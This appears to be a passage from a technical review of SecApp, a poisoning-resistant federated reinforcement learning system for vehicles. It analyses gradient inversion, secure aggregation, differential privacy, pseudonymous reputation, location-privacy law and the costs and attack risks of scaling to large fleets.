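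Those tests used a two-layer network with random starting weights, and the method needs a classification loss. The method would not work directly on SecApp, whose neurons use the sigmoid function. A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so every state affects every neuron and the attacker cannot carry out the method's first step.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result. It studied attacks that search for an image whose gradient matches the observed one, and found that they are unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised image networks, even with one image per batch. The two findings are compatible because they concern different attacks and networks. The risk depends heavily on the network, so an operator would have to test its own network.

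Researchers have demonstrated inversion for reinforcement learning too, but only on small amounts of data at a time. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes itself as the first study of such attacks. The attacker guesses a state, action, reward and next state, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one the client shared. Several guesses can fit the same gradient, so the attack also penalises rewards outside the possible range and next states that are unlikely under a learned model of the environment. The attacker needs to know 0.3% of the training data beforehand.

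In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the mean squared error in the recovered states was about 0.000001 for one transition and 0.0003 for a batch of ten. In the video game Pong, where the states are images, batches larger than three often produced only noise. The experiments, which also included a car-racing game, all used gradients from a value function. SecApp's vehicles don't send these gradients.

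*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, an attack on policy learning itself. TRACE reconstructs what a moving agent's camera saw and what the agent did, using each recovered frame to help reconstruct the next. It recovered the actions almost perfectly. The images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.8 decibels, which means a typical pixel error of about 11% of the brightness range. The attack requires the server to receive a separate gradient for every time step, in order.

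A SecApp vehicle instead averages 512 trajectories of up to 1,500 steps each into one update. Those trajectories contain up to 768,000 states, or about 6.1 million numbers, while the update contains only 134,145 numbers. The update alone therefore can't determine all the states.

*Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (Salehi, Aras and colleagues, 2026) simulates vehicles that learn to choose routes through traffic. After 100 rounds, a roadside server could use the vehicles' updates to infer their starting roads with 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. This is worrying for drivers because a private car's starting road is often the street where its owner lives.

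### What SecApp keeps private

Zhang and colleagues write that federated reinforcement learning preserves the privacy of each agent's data, but they do not measure privacy. Their experiments may involve little private data, because the vehicles learn from scenarios that the digital twin generates. The twin's operator therefore already has most of what could be learned from an update.

Real data enters SecApp through the digital twin. HighwayDT's drone recordings and live data include the cars of people who may take no part in the training, so keeping trajectories on the participating vehicles does not protect those people's privacy.

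The conflict between privacy and screening becomes serious when vehicles train on data from their own driving. That is also when they contribute most, because they bring experience that the digital twin lacks.

### Why secure aggregation blocks the filter

*Secure aggregation* is cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose vehicles A, B and C want to send 1.0, 1.2 and −8. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C, the server receives

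$$1.0+50+20=71,\qquad 1.2-50+30=-18.8,\qquad -8-20-30=-58$$

The secret numbers cancel in the sum, which is −5.8. The server can't tell whether one vehicle sent −8 or all three sent about −1.9. Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a wide range that a masked value reveals nothing on its own.

SecApp's majority test needs the distance between every pair of updates, which is 45 distances for ten vehicles. Its history test needs each update's distance from the last aggregate. The server can't compute any of these distances from the sum of the updates alone, nor can it use the median, Krum, FLTrust or FedPG-BR. It can still compute the plain average, but a single malicious vehicle can reverse the average's direction.

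Secure aggregation also protects less than it seems to. If ten participants each compute a gradient from 12 images, the average of their gradients is the gradient of one batch of 120. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi could invert gradients from batches in this range, so the server might recover the images without knowing whose they were. However, their tests used 64-bit arithmetic, and the rounding in a secure-aggregation system could make the attack fail. They also note that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

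### Checking updates that the server can't see

The simplest compromise is to sum the updates in small groups and screen the sums. Ten vehicles could form five pairs, so that the server compares five sums. One attacker can corrupt a pair's sum, so three attackers in different pairs would corrupt most of the sums. If the server screened individual updates, five attackers would be needed to remove the honest majority. Each vehicle's privacy also depends on a single partner, which can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other vehicle's.

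Encrypting only part of each update is another compromise. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a system for monitoring drivers, combines selective encryption with differential privacy. If SecApp's server could read only the unencrypted part, it could measure distances only in that part, and an attacker would put the poison in the encrypted part.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a vehicle prove a statement about its update without revealing the update. The simplest useful statement is that the update's length is within a set limit. In the earlier example of seven vehicles, five honest values averaged 1.0 and two attackers sent −8. With a limit of 1.4, the largest honest value, the attackers could send values no lower than −1.4, and the plain average would be at least 0.31 instead of −1.57.

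Limiting the length of updates works less well when honest updates are noisy, because the limit must be high enough to accept them. If the noise is three times as long as the true gradient, a typical honest update is about 3.2 times as long as that gradient. Attackers can send updates of that same length in the direction opposite to the true gradient, and they reverse the average update once they make up 24% of the fleet.

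A vehicle could also prove that its update lies within a fixed distance R of the last aggregate, which the server can publish. This would preserve part of SecApp's history test under secure aggregation. If a fraction α of vehicles always submits updates at distance R from the last aggregate, in the same direction, while honest updates stay steady, the aggregate settles at a distance of αR/(1 − α) from the honest average. With two attackers in ten vehicles, that distance is R/4. The fixed limit also prevents the runaway escalation that is possible with a fixed λ. The majority test can't be adapted in this way, because no vehicle can prove anything about its distance from updates it hasn't seen.

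Al Zami, Uddin and Nguyen (2025), in *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning*, combine a digital twin with encrypted updates and zero-knowledge proofs in a network where a drone collects updates from devices on the ground. They report up to 29.6% lower energy use than conventional federated learning, due to better flight paths, transmission power and processing rates. Their energy model includes training and communication but not producing or checking proofs, so the result isn't evidence that the proofs use little energy.

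The number of operations a proof must cover gives a rough idea of how much work it takes. To prove the length of a SecApp update, a vehicle has to prove 134,145 squarings. To prove that it computed the update correctly from its trajectories, it would have to prove every pass through the network, which is about 300 billion multiplications, or around two million times as many operations. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the trajectories were genuine.

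Two servers could jointly run SecApp's full filter. A vehicle splits each number into two random-looking shares, for example 1.2 into 7.5 and −6.3, and sends one to each server. The servers then compute the distances together and learn only which updates pass. With ten vehicles, the majority test takes about six million joint squarings per round. In a standard method, each server sends the other one masked eight-byte number per squaring, which adds up to 48 MB per round and 97 GB over 2,000 rounds, not counting the random values that the servers must prepare beforehand.

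That traffic is manageable between data centres. Finding two operators for the servers is harder, because they must be independent. If they combined their data, they could reconstruct every update, so drivers would have no protection from a manufacturer that ran both servers.

### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits what an output reveals by adding random noise. Its strength is a number ε. Changing one protected item, such as one trajectory, may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. For noise from a bell curve, Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, give the standard condition

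$$s\ \ge\ \frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter, and S is the maximum distance the update can move when the protected item changes.

Each vehicle adds its own noise, so the noise also separates honest vehicles from one another. For two vehicles and m parameters, the typical distance is

$$s\sqrt{2m}=s\sqrt{2\times134{,}145}\approx518\,s$$

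SecApp's majority test counts two updates as close if they are within ψ = 1. Noise of 0.002 per parameter is enough by itself to put two updates that far apart. The table shows how much noise useful privacy guarantees would need, with ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and each trajectory's gradient capped at a length of 1.

| What the noise protects | Noise per parameter | Typical distance between two honest updates |
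|---|---|---|
| One trajectory of 512, in one round | 0.019 | 9.8 |
| One trajectory in every round, over 2,000 rounds | 0.85 | 440 |
| A vehicle's whole update, in one round | 9.7 | 5,000 |

The operator could raise ψ to allow for the noise. The noise on so many parameters adds up to a predictable distance, about 518s give or take s, so the new threshold could be quite exact. But an attacker could leave out the noise and use the same allowance for a deliberate push in one direction.

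In the first row of the table, the server raises ψ to 9.9 to keep its original tolerance. An attacker that adds no noise can then send a gradient 7.0 away from the true one and still count as close to honest vehicles. If the true gradient has a length of 1, the attacker can send −6 along the same direction. Two such attackers among ten vehicles change the average along that direction from 1 to (8 − 12)/10 = −0.4. Averaging cancels most of the honest vehicles' noise but not the attackers' shift.

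The history test works no better. The central update is itself noisy, so it lies about 7.3 from the last aggregate. With λ = 10, the server would accept any update within 73. If λ were set to the theorem's limit, the server would accept only updates within 2.6, which would exclude every honest update and let a vehicle pass only if it left out the noise.

Hossain and colleagues used this principle to build an attack on supervised federated learning. Malicious participants add harmful noise that resembles the privacy noise, and adjust it according to the losses from earlier rounds. The attack got past three detectors: one checked the length of updates, one their accuracy, and one both. It was more successful than a simpler attack with random malicious devices by 6.8%, 12.6% and 13.8% respectively. As a defence, the researchers train a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the privacy noise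 level, which limits attackers' ability to disguise harmful noise.

### The price of privacy and robustness together

*Fixing by Mixing* bounds the squared error of a modified Krum rule at 10.5 times the variance of honest updates when three of ten participants are malicious. Privacy noise with standard deviation s in each of an update's m coordinates adds ms² to that variance. To keep the bound below 1, the square of the largest possible gradient's length, each vehicle would need about 11,500 trajectories per round to protect a single trajectory in that round. A plain average of ten honest vehicles would need about 1,100 per vehicle, so robustness raises the data requirement about tenfold here. The calculation leaves out the ordinary noise in the gradients, but the bound is a worst case, so a real system might manage with less.

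Both figures grow with the square root of the number of parameters, so a smaller network would help. A policy with eight inputs, one layer of 16 neurons and one output has 161 parameters, which reduces the distance due to noise from 518s to 18s. Zhang and colleagues tried networks of different depths but report no results for narrower ones.

Some systems accept a weaker guarantee. Salehi and colleagues replace each parameter with a single random bit whose odds depend on the parameter's value. With ε = 0.3 per parameter, this cut the accuracy of guessing a vehicle's starting road from 91% to 22%. The accuracy was 30% in a variant where pairs of vehicles coordinate their randomness so that their errors partly cancel. Both figures are at least twice the accuracy of random guessing.

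The guarantee covers each parameter separately. For a network of SecApp's size, simply adding up the parameters' ε values gives 40,000 for the whole update, which is no formal protection. The researchers also analyse a version that protects one complete upload. Even the per-parameter version would defeat a distance test, because two vehicles with identical parameters would typically appear 4.7 times as far apart as the most different unprotected updates could be.

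Noise also impairs learning. When He and Anle added noise with a variance of 0.01, the share of actions that their attack recovered in Hopper fell from 81% to 10%, but the policy's reward also fell, from 95.5 to 35.

If drivers trust the server, it can screen the original updates and add noise only to the result. The filter then works normally, and the noise protects drivers from anyone who studies the shared policy. However, the privacy calculation has to include the filter, because changing one trajectory could change which updates pass. This is probably the most workable arrangement for a fleet whose manufacturer already holds its drivers' data.

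### The twin as a tracking system

A digital twin that checks vehicles' updates against their driving has to know where the vehicles are. The twin in *Resilient Federated Learning for Vehicular Networks* uses its roadside measurements to predict each car's path 5 to 30 seconds ahead. For longer predictions, it uses the car's heading and past turning patterns at junctions. The system also ties each update cryptographically to the vehicle's identity and verifies it using a blockchain, a shared record designed to prevent later changes. The cars keep their trajectories on board, but the infrastructure collects much of the same information.

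Blurring the positions would protect drivers' privacy but make the checks useless. If position errors grew from half a metre to 100 metres, the typical error in a car's measured acceleration would rise from 1.2 to about 245 m/s². A better option would be for the roadside unit to make the comparison itself, report only whether the update is plausible, and delete the track, although drivers would still have to trust that the track had been deleted.

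### Pseudonyms and reputation

Connected vehicles can hide their identities by changing pseudonyms, but a server needs a stable identity to build a record of a vehicle's conduct. In FedTrident, the road-surface classifier that rates its vehicles, Liu and Papadimitratos try to meet both needs by giving each vehicle certificates that last from minutes to hours and don't reveal who holds them. The server can link a vehicle's updates within one training run, so it can rate and exclude the vehicle, but it can't link the vehicle's participation across runs. An authority can trace a pseudonym back to the vehicle and revoke its credentials.

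Screening is harder when a training run outlasts a vehicle's certificate. If each of SecApp's 2,000 rounds took a minute, training would last 33 hours, and a vehicle with hourly certificates would change its pseudonym about 33 times. Someone would have to carry its rating over from one pseudonym to the next. If the rating reset with each change, an attacker could send two bad updates under each pseudonym and never reach the third in a row that leads to exclusion. Keeping an excluded vehicle out of later runs also depends on the authority, since the server wouldn't recognise the vehicle under a new pseudonym.

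SecApp doesn't need a record of individual vehicles, so changing pseudonyms between rounds wouldn't affect its filter. Fang and colleagues' ensemble is more vulnerable because it groups vehicles by identity, so an attacker with a series of pseudonyms could join one group after another.

Pseudonyms may also fail to hide the driver. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a server can match updates from models trained on motion-sensor data to individual vehicles, because each vehicle's data leaves distinctive traces. If the same holds for driving policies, a server could link successive pseudonyms by comparing updates. This could preserve a vehicle's reputation when its pseudonym changes, but it could also be used to follow the driver.

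### Legal limits on location data

Liu and Papadimitratos cite privacy laws in Europe, California and China as a reason not to collect vehicles' data centrally. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists location data as an identifier. An operator needs a legal basis to process such data, must limit it to what a stated purpose requires, and may keep it only as long as necessary. Pseudonymous data generally still count as personal if the operator can link them to someone. California's Consumer Privacy Act treats precise location as sensitive and lets consumers limit its use. China's Personal Information Protection Law treats a person's movements as sensitive and requires separate consent when consent is the legal basis.

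These laws don't forbid a twin that tracks vehicles for security, but they make it harder to keep the tracks indefinitely or reuse them for another purpose. A blockchain that permanently ties updates to vehicles is a particular problem in Europe, where people can in many cases require an operator to erase their data.

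## Scaling from ten vehicles to a fleet

SecApp has worked in tests with up to 40 agents, while a real fleet could have many thousands. Comparing that many updates is probably computationally feasible, but it is harder to simulate enough driving, draw a safe sample of vehicles for each round and treat a varied fleet fairly.

### Comparing every pair of updates

Zhang and colleagues raised the number of agents from 10 to 40 and kept 20% of them malicious. SecApp's no-collision rate stayed at 100%, while the rates for the median and the trimmed mean stayed around or below 20% under one of the attacks. The larger groups were not a harder test for a majority rule, because the malicious share never changed. The extra agents also drove in variations of the same highway, so they may not have made the groups more varied.

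SecApp spent about 10 seconds on aggregation over 2,000 rounds, compared with 46 seconds for FABA and 48 for FLTrust. These timings are a poor guide to how the methods would scale. With two attackers among ten vehicles, FABA needs only 19 distance calculations per round and SecApp's majority test needs 45, so FABA's longer time probably comes from its implementation. FLTrust's time may include computing the server's own gradient. FLTrust then makes one comparison per vehicle, whereas SecApp compares every pair. K vehicles form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 vehicles, 780 for 40 and 499,500 for 1,000.

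If these comparisons accounted for all of SecApp's 10 seconds and the time grew in proportion to their number, a fleet of 1,000 would need 31 hours of aggregation over 2,000 rounds. That estimate is pessimistic because the 499,500 distances take about 67 billion squarings per round, and the researchers' graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090, can do tens of trillions of simple operations per second. Zhang and colleagues warn that the quadratic growth makes exact comparison impractical in many scenarios. But with a network as small as theirs, it may not become a serious problem until the fleet reaches about 100,000 vehicles, which form five billion pairs.

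One proposal for large fleets is *approximate nearest-neighbour search*. One version, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts updates into buckets so that similar updates usually share a bucket, and the server compares only updates in the same bucket. The method saves most when each item has few close neighbours, but an honest update in SecApp should be close to the updates from more than half of the fleet. If 800 of 1,000 vehicles are honest and all their updates agree, 319,600 of the 499,500 pairs are true neighbours. A search that checks each of those pairs can skip at most 36% of the comparisons.

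The search also makes mistakes. If it finds only 90% of each update's true neighbours, an honest update needs about 56% of the fleet near it to pass the majority test, so the rule tolerates about 44% malicious vehicles instead of nearly 50%. If the search counts updates slightly beyond ψ as neighbours, it could let an attacker's update through. This is most dangerous if that update becomes the central one, which sets the radius for the history test. The server could prevent this by calculating the central update's exact distance from the other 999. Zhang and colleagues consider the approximation adequate but give no error rates.

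More simply, the server could compare each update with 100 others chosen at random, which takes at most 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 vehicles. An update with 80% of the fleet nearby would match about 80 of the 100, with a standard deviation of about 4, so it would almost never fall below half. The server would risk misjudging only updates with close to 50% of the fleet nearby.

### Larger models

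Each comparison takes more arithmetic as the number of parameters grows. The largest network that Zhang and colleagues tested has about 266,000 parameters, twice as many as their standard one. A network that drives from camera images could have 100 million. Comparing 1,000 updates of that size would still take only seconds of arithmetic per round, but storing them would take 400 GB at four bytes per parameter.

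Uploading large model updates would be the bigger problem. *Resilient Federated Learning for Vehicular Networks*, the paper that introduces DTB-FL, assumes an average upload speed of 15 megabits per second. At that speed, a vehicle could send SecApp's standard update in 0.3 seconds, but an update with 100 million parameters would take three and a half minutes. Over 2,000 rounds, the larger updates would occupy the vehicle's connection for five days.

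The operator would also have to reset ψ. If two updates differ by the same typical amount in every parameter, the distance between them grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This distance would be 27 times as large for the camera network, so the default ψ of 1 would probably reject honest updates.

### The cost of simulated driving

Simulation is likely to take far more computing than screening, and the 10 seconds of aggregation do not include it. Ten agents that each record 512 trajectories in 2,000 rounds produce 10.24 million trajectories, and the server's own samples add about a million more. A trajectory can last 1,500 steps. If each step represents 0.01 seconds, the initial value in Zhang and colleagues' setup, the agents' trajectories add up to as much as 4.9 years of driving. Ten copies of the highway running in real time would need up to about six months to simulate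 this, so the simulator must run much faster than real time or many trajectories must end early.

At the same batch size, 1,000 vehicles would record a billion trajectories. Each vehicle should need fewer as the fleet grows, but attackers reduce the saving. Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, analyse a server-based method called ByzPG. To reach a given level of convergence with K agents and a malicious share α, each agent needs a number of trajectories that grows in proportion to

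$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{K}}+\frac{1}{K}$$

Without attackers, a fleet of 1,000 needs 100 times fewer trajectories per vehicle than a fleet of ten, so the total stays the same. If 20% of the vehicles in each fleet are malicious, the larger fleet needs only 16 times fewer trajectories per vehicle, and the total rises about sixfold. These figures leave out constants and assume that all vehicles face the same environment.

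It is also unclear how much work it takes to keep many twins up to date. In DTB-FL's simulations, a training round took 8.6 seconds with 200 vehicles and 12.4 seconds with 800. The paper estimates that about 4.4 of the 8.6 seconds are spent waiting for the slowest of the ten selected vehicles, but it doesn't give a separate time for updating the twin. Even a separate figure wouldn't show how much work a twin like HighwayDT needs, because DTB-FL's twin stores only a short list of numbers for each vehicle. A fleet that drives in many regions would need recordings from many roads, and new ones whenever a road or its traffic changed.

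### Drawing a sample each round

A server can reduce these costs by using only some of the vehicles in each round, as DTB-FL does when it picks 10 of 200. The danger is that a fleet with an honest majority can produce a sample without one. If the server draws n vehicles at random from a large fleet with a malicious share α, the chance that at least half of them are malicious is

$$\sum_{j\ge n/2}\binom{n}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

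The table gives the expected number of such rounds in a training run of 2,000.

| Vehicles drawn per round | 20% of fleet malicious | 30% of fleet malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 301 |
| 20 | 5 | 96 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 100 | under 0.000001 | 0.04 |

If 20% of the fleet is malicious and each round draws ten vehicles at random, attackers make up at least half of the sample in 3.3% of rounds. If each round draws 50, this happens in about two rounds per million.

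For SecApp, about 53 of the 66 bad rounds would be ties, in which neither side has the six matching updates that the majority test requires, so the server would have to raise ψ. In the other 13, attackers would have a majority. If they all sent the same update, it would become the central one and pass the history test however extreme it was, so one such round could ruin the policy. If λ stayed within the theorem's limit, the aggregate could move by at most ψ in a round, and the damage would be much smaller.

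Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not include this risk because every agent took part in every round. If 20% of vehicles are malicious, drawing 50 per round would nearly remove the risk, but would require five times as many uploads and trajectories as drawing ten.

The calculation also assumes that the server draws vehicles at random, but DTB-FL picks the highest-ranked ones. All vehicles start with the same reputation, so attackers with fast computers and good connections would be picked first. In a fleet of 200 with 30% malicious, 60 attackers would compete for ten places. The experiments assigned malicious vehicles at random, so they didn't test this.

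### Unusual but honest vehicles

A larger fleet drives in more kinds of places, which moves honest updates further apart. Suppose noise alone puts two honest updates 0.8 apart, and the true gradients for motorway and city driving differ by 0.9. A motorway update and a city update are then typically √(0.8² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 apart, which is more than SecApp's ψ of 1.

If 60% of the fleet drives on motorways and 40% in cities, the motorway updates pass the majority test and the city updates fail. A loose history test may readmit the city vehicles, but one that stays within the theorem's limit on λ will reject them round after round, so the fleet would end up with a motorway policy. If motorways, cities and country roads each had a third of the fleet and differed equally from one another, no update would pass until the server raised ψ to about 1.2, which would give attackers the same extra leeway.

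Adding vehicles does not solve this, because the test depends on the proportion of the fleet rather than the number of vehicles. If a tenth of a fleet of 1,000 meets a rare hazard, about 100 updates reflect it, but 100 colluding attackers could produce a similar cluster of updates.

Selecting vehicles by connection quality can also exclude some kinds of experience. DTB-FL gives lower priority to vehicles heading for roads with poor coverage, where driving conditions may differ. Its paper checks for lost variety using the ten classes in its image dataset, and reports that an average round included 9.6 of them. But it also reports that each class appeared in only 46 to 53 of 100 rounds, or about five classes per round on average. These figures contradict each other, so the check doesn't show whether variety was lost.

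### Groups and local majorities

Grouping similar vehicles is one way to make honest updates more alike. *Hierarchical Federated Transfer Learning in Digital Twin-Based Vehicular Networks* groups vehicles into six types: cars, emergency vehicles, buses, delivery vehicles, specialised vehicles such as road-maintenance trucks, and motorcycles. Each type starts from a pre-trained model and adjusts it with its own data. In scaling tests on vehicle-movement data, the method averaged 82.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for ordinary federated learning, but needed slightly more communication. Grouping also makes sense for driving policies, since a loaded bus and a motorcycle brake differently.

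The grouping also hides individual updates from the central server. A head vehicle combines its group's updates, and the server accepts or rejects the result according to the group's average data-quality score. If nine vehicles score 0.9 and an attacker scores 0.1, the average is still 0.82. The attacker may not score badly, because each vehicle calculates its own score. A group can also shrink to a single vehicle, which leaves no other vehicle to compare it with.

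Attackers need fewer vehicles if they can concentrate them in particular groups. Suppose 1,000 vehicles form 100 groups of ten, each group follows its own majority, and the server follows the majority of groups. Attackers can control the result with six vehicles in each of 51 groups, or 306 in total, instead of the 501 needed in an ungrouped fleet. With larger groups, the requirement falls towards a quarter of the fleet. Random assignment makes this concentration unlikely, but grouping by region lets attackers gather in one place, and grouping by type can put every vehicle with the same software flaw in the same group.

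Controlling the head vehicles would be easier still. If the server receives only what the heads send, 51 malicious heads, or 5.1% of the fleet, are enough. HaghighiFard and Coleri choose heads for stable communication and computing power, which a well-equipped attacker could offer. Their comparison between clusters would favour the attackers if most heads were malicious.

Keeping a separate policy for each group would contain the damage. A poisoned bus policy would not affect cars, though every bus would still be at risk.

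### Vehicles that drop out

Moving vehicles lose their connections. At 120 km/h, a vehicle crosses 2 km of coverage in a minute, or about seven of DTB-FL's rounds. When average speeds rose from 30 to 120 km/h in DTB-FL's simulations, accuracy fell by more than 20% in systems without a twin to predict connections and by less than 5% in systems with one. In another test, vehicles moved to a new server after an average of five rounds. Accuracy was 85% when vehicles kept their reputations and 72% when they started with new ones. Both tests used image classification, so they don't show how lost connections would affect a driving policy.

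SecApp's published algorithm expects an update from every vehicle. Suppose a group has eight honest vehicles and two attackers, and three of the honest vehicles drop out. If the server still requires six matching updates, the five remaining honest vehicles can't pass the majority test. If it requires a majority of only the seven updates that arrive, four matches are enough and the honest vehicles pass, but the attackers now send 29% of the updates instead of 20%.

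In a fleet with 20% malicious vehicles, attackers send half of the updates the server receives if three quarters of the honest vehicles drop out. With 40% malicious vehicles, this happens if only a third of the honest ones drop out. An attacker could cause such losses by jamming the radio links of honest vehicles. The server could skip any round in which too few vehicles reply, but the attacker could then stop training altogether.

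Lost messages can also lower an honest vehicle's reliability score. HaghighiFard and Coleri's score includes how often a vehicle contributes, so a vehicle with poor network coverage gets less weight even if its updates are good.

### Training without a server

SecApp depends on a central server, and Zhang and colleagues list training without one as future work. Jordan and colleagues had already proposed such a method, DecByzPG, in 2024. They describe it as the first federated reinforcement learning method to tolerate malicious agents without a trusted server.

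Without a server, attackers can send different values to different vehicles, making the honest vehicles' policies drift apart. DecByzPG therefore adds an agreement procedure to robust aggregation to keep those policies close. It tolerates attacks only if less than a quarter of the vehicles are malicious, whereas the server-based version tolerates just under half. A vehicle that fails to send its update counts as malicious, so if 20% of the fleet is already malicious, the guarantee holds only if less than another 5% drops out.

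DecByzPG also assumes that every agent can exchange messages with every other agent in synchronised rounds. With 1,000 vehicles and SecApp's standard network, one full exchange would take 999,000 messages and 536 GB of data. Sending its messages one at a time at 15 megabits per second would take each vehicle nearly five minutes. With a central server, the vehicles would need only 1,000 uploads, about 0.5 GB in total. Like the server-based version, DecByzPG assumes identical environments, so it suits a small group of similar vehicles better than a national fleet.

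In more recent work, vehicles exchange models only with their current neighbours. Demir and colleagues simulated such a network for detecting malicious radio messages, using plain averaging to combine the models. In one attack, the attackers relabelled malicious messages as harmless in the training data of well-connected vehicles. When they relabelled every malicious message in the data of 25 vehicles, the network missed 54–56% of malicious messages, depending on how the attackers measured connectedness. It missed 67–70% with 47 vehicles and 84–86% with 70. The range for 47 vehicles corrects a row in which two printed figures appear to have been swapped.

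A stricter rule than the plain average would help, but each vehicle would have few updates to compare. If each vehicle has four neighbours and 20% of the fleet is malicious, the chance that at least three neighbours are malicious is 2.7%. In a fleet of 1,000, about 22 honest vehicles would have mostly malicious neighbours at any moment, and each could pass a poisoned policy on to the next vehicles it met.
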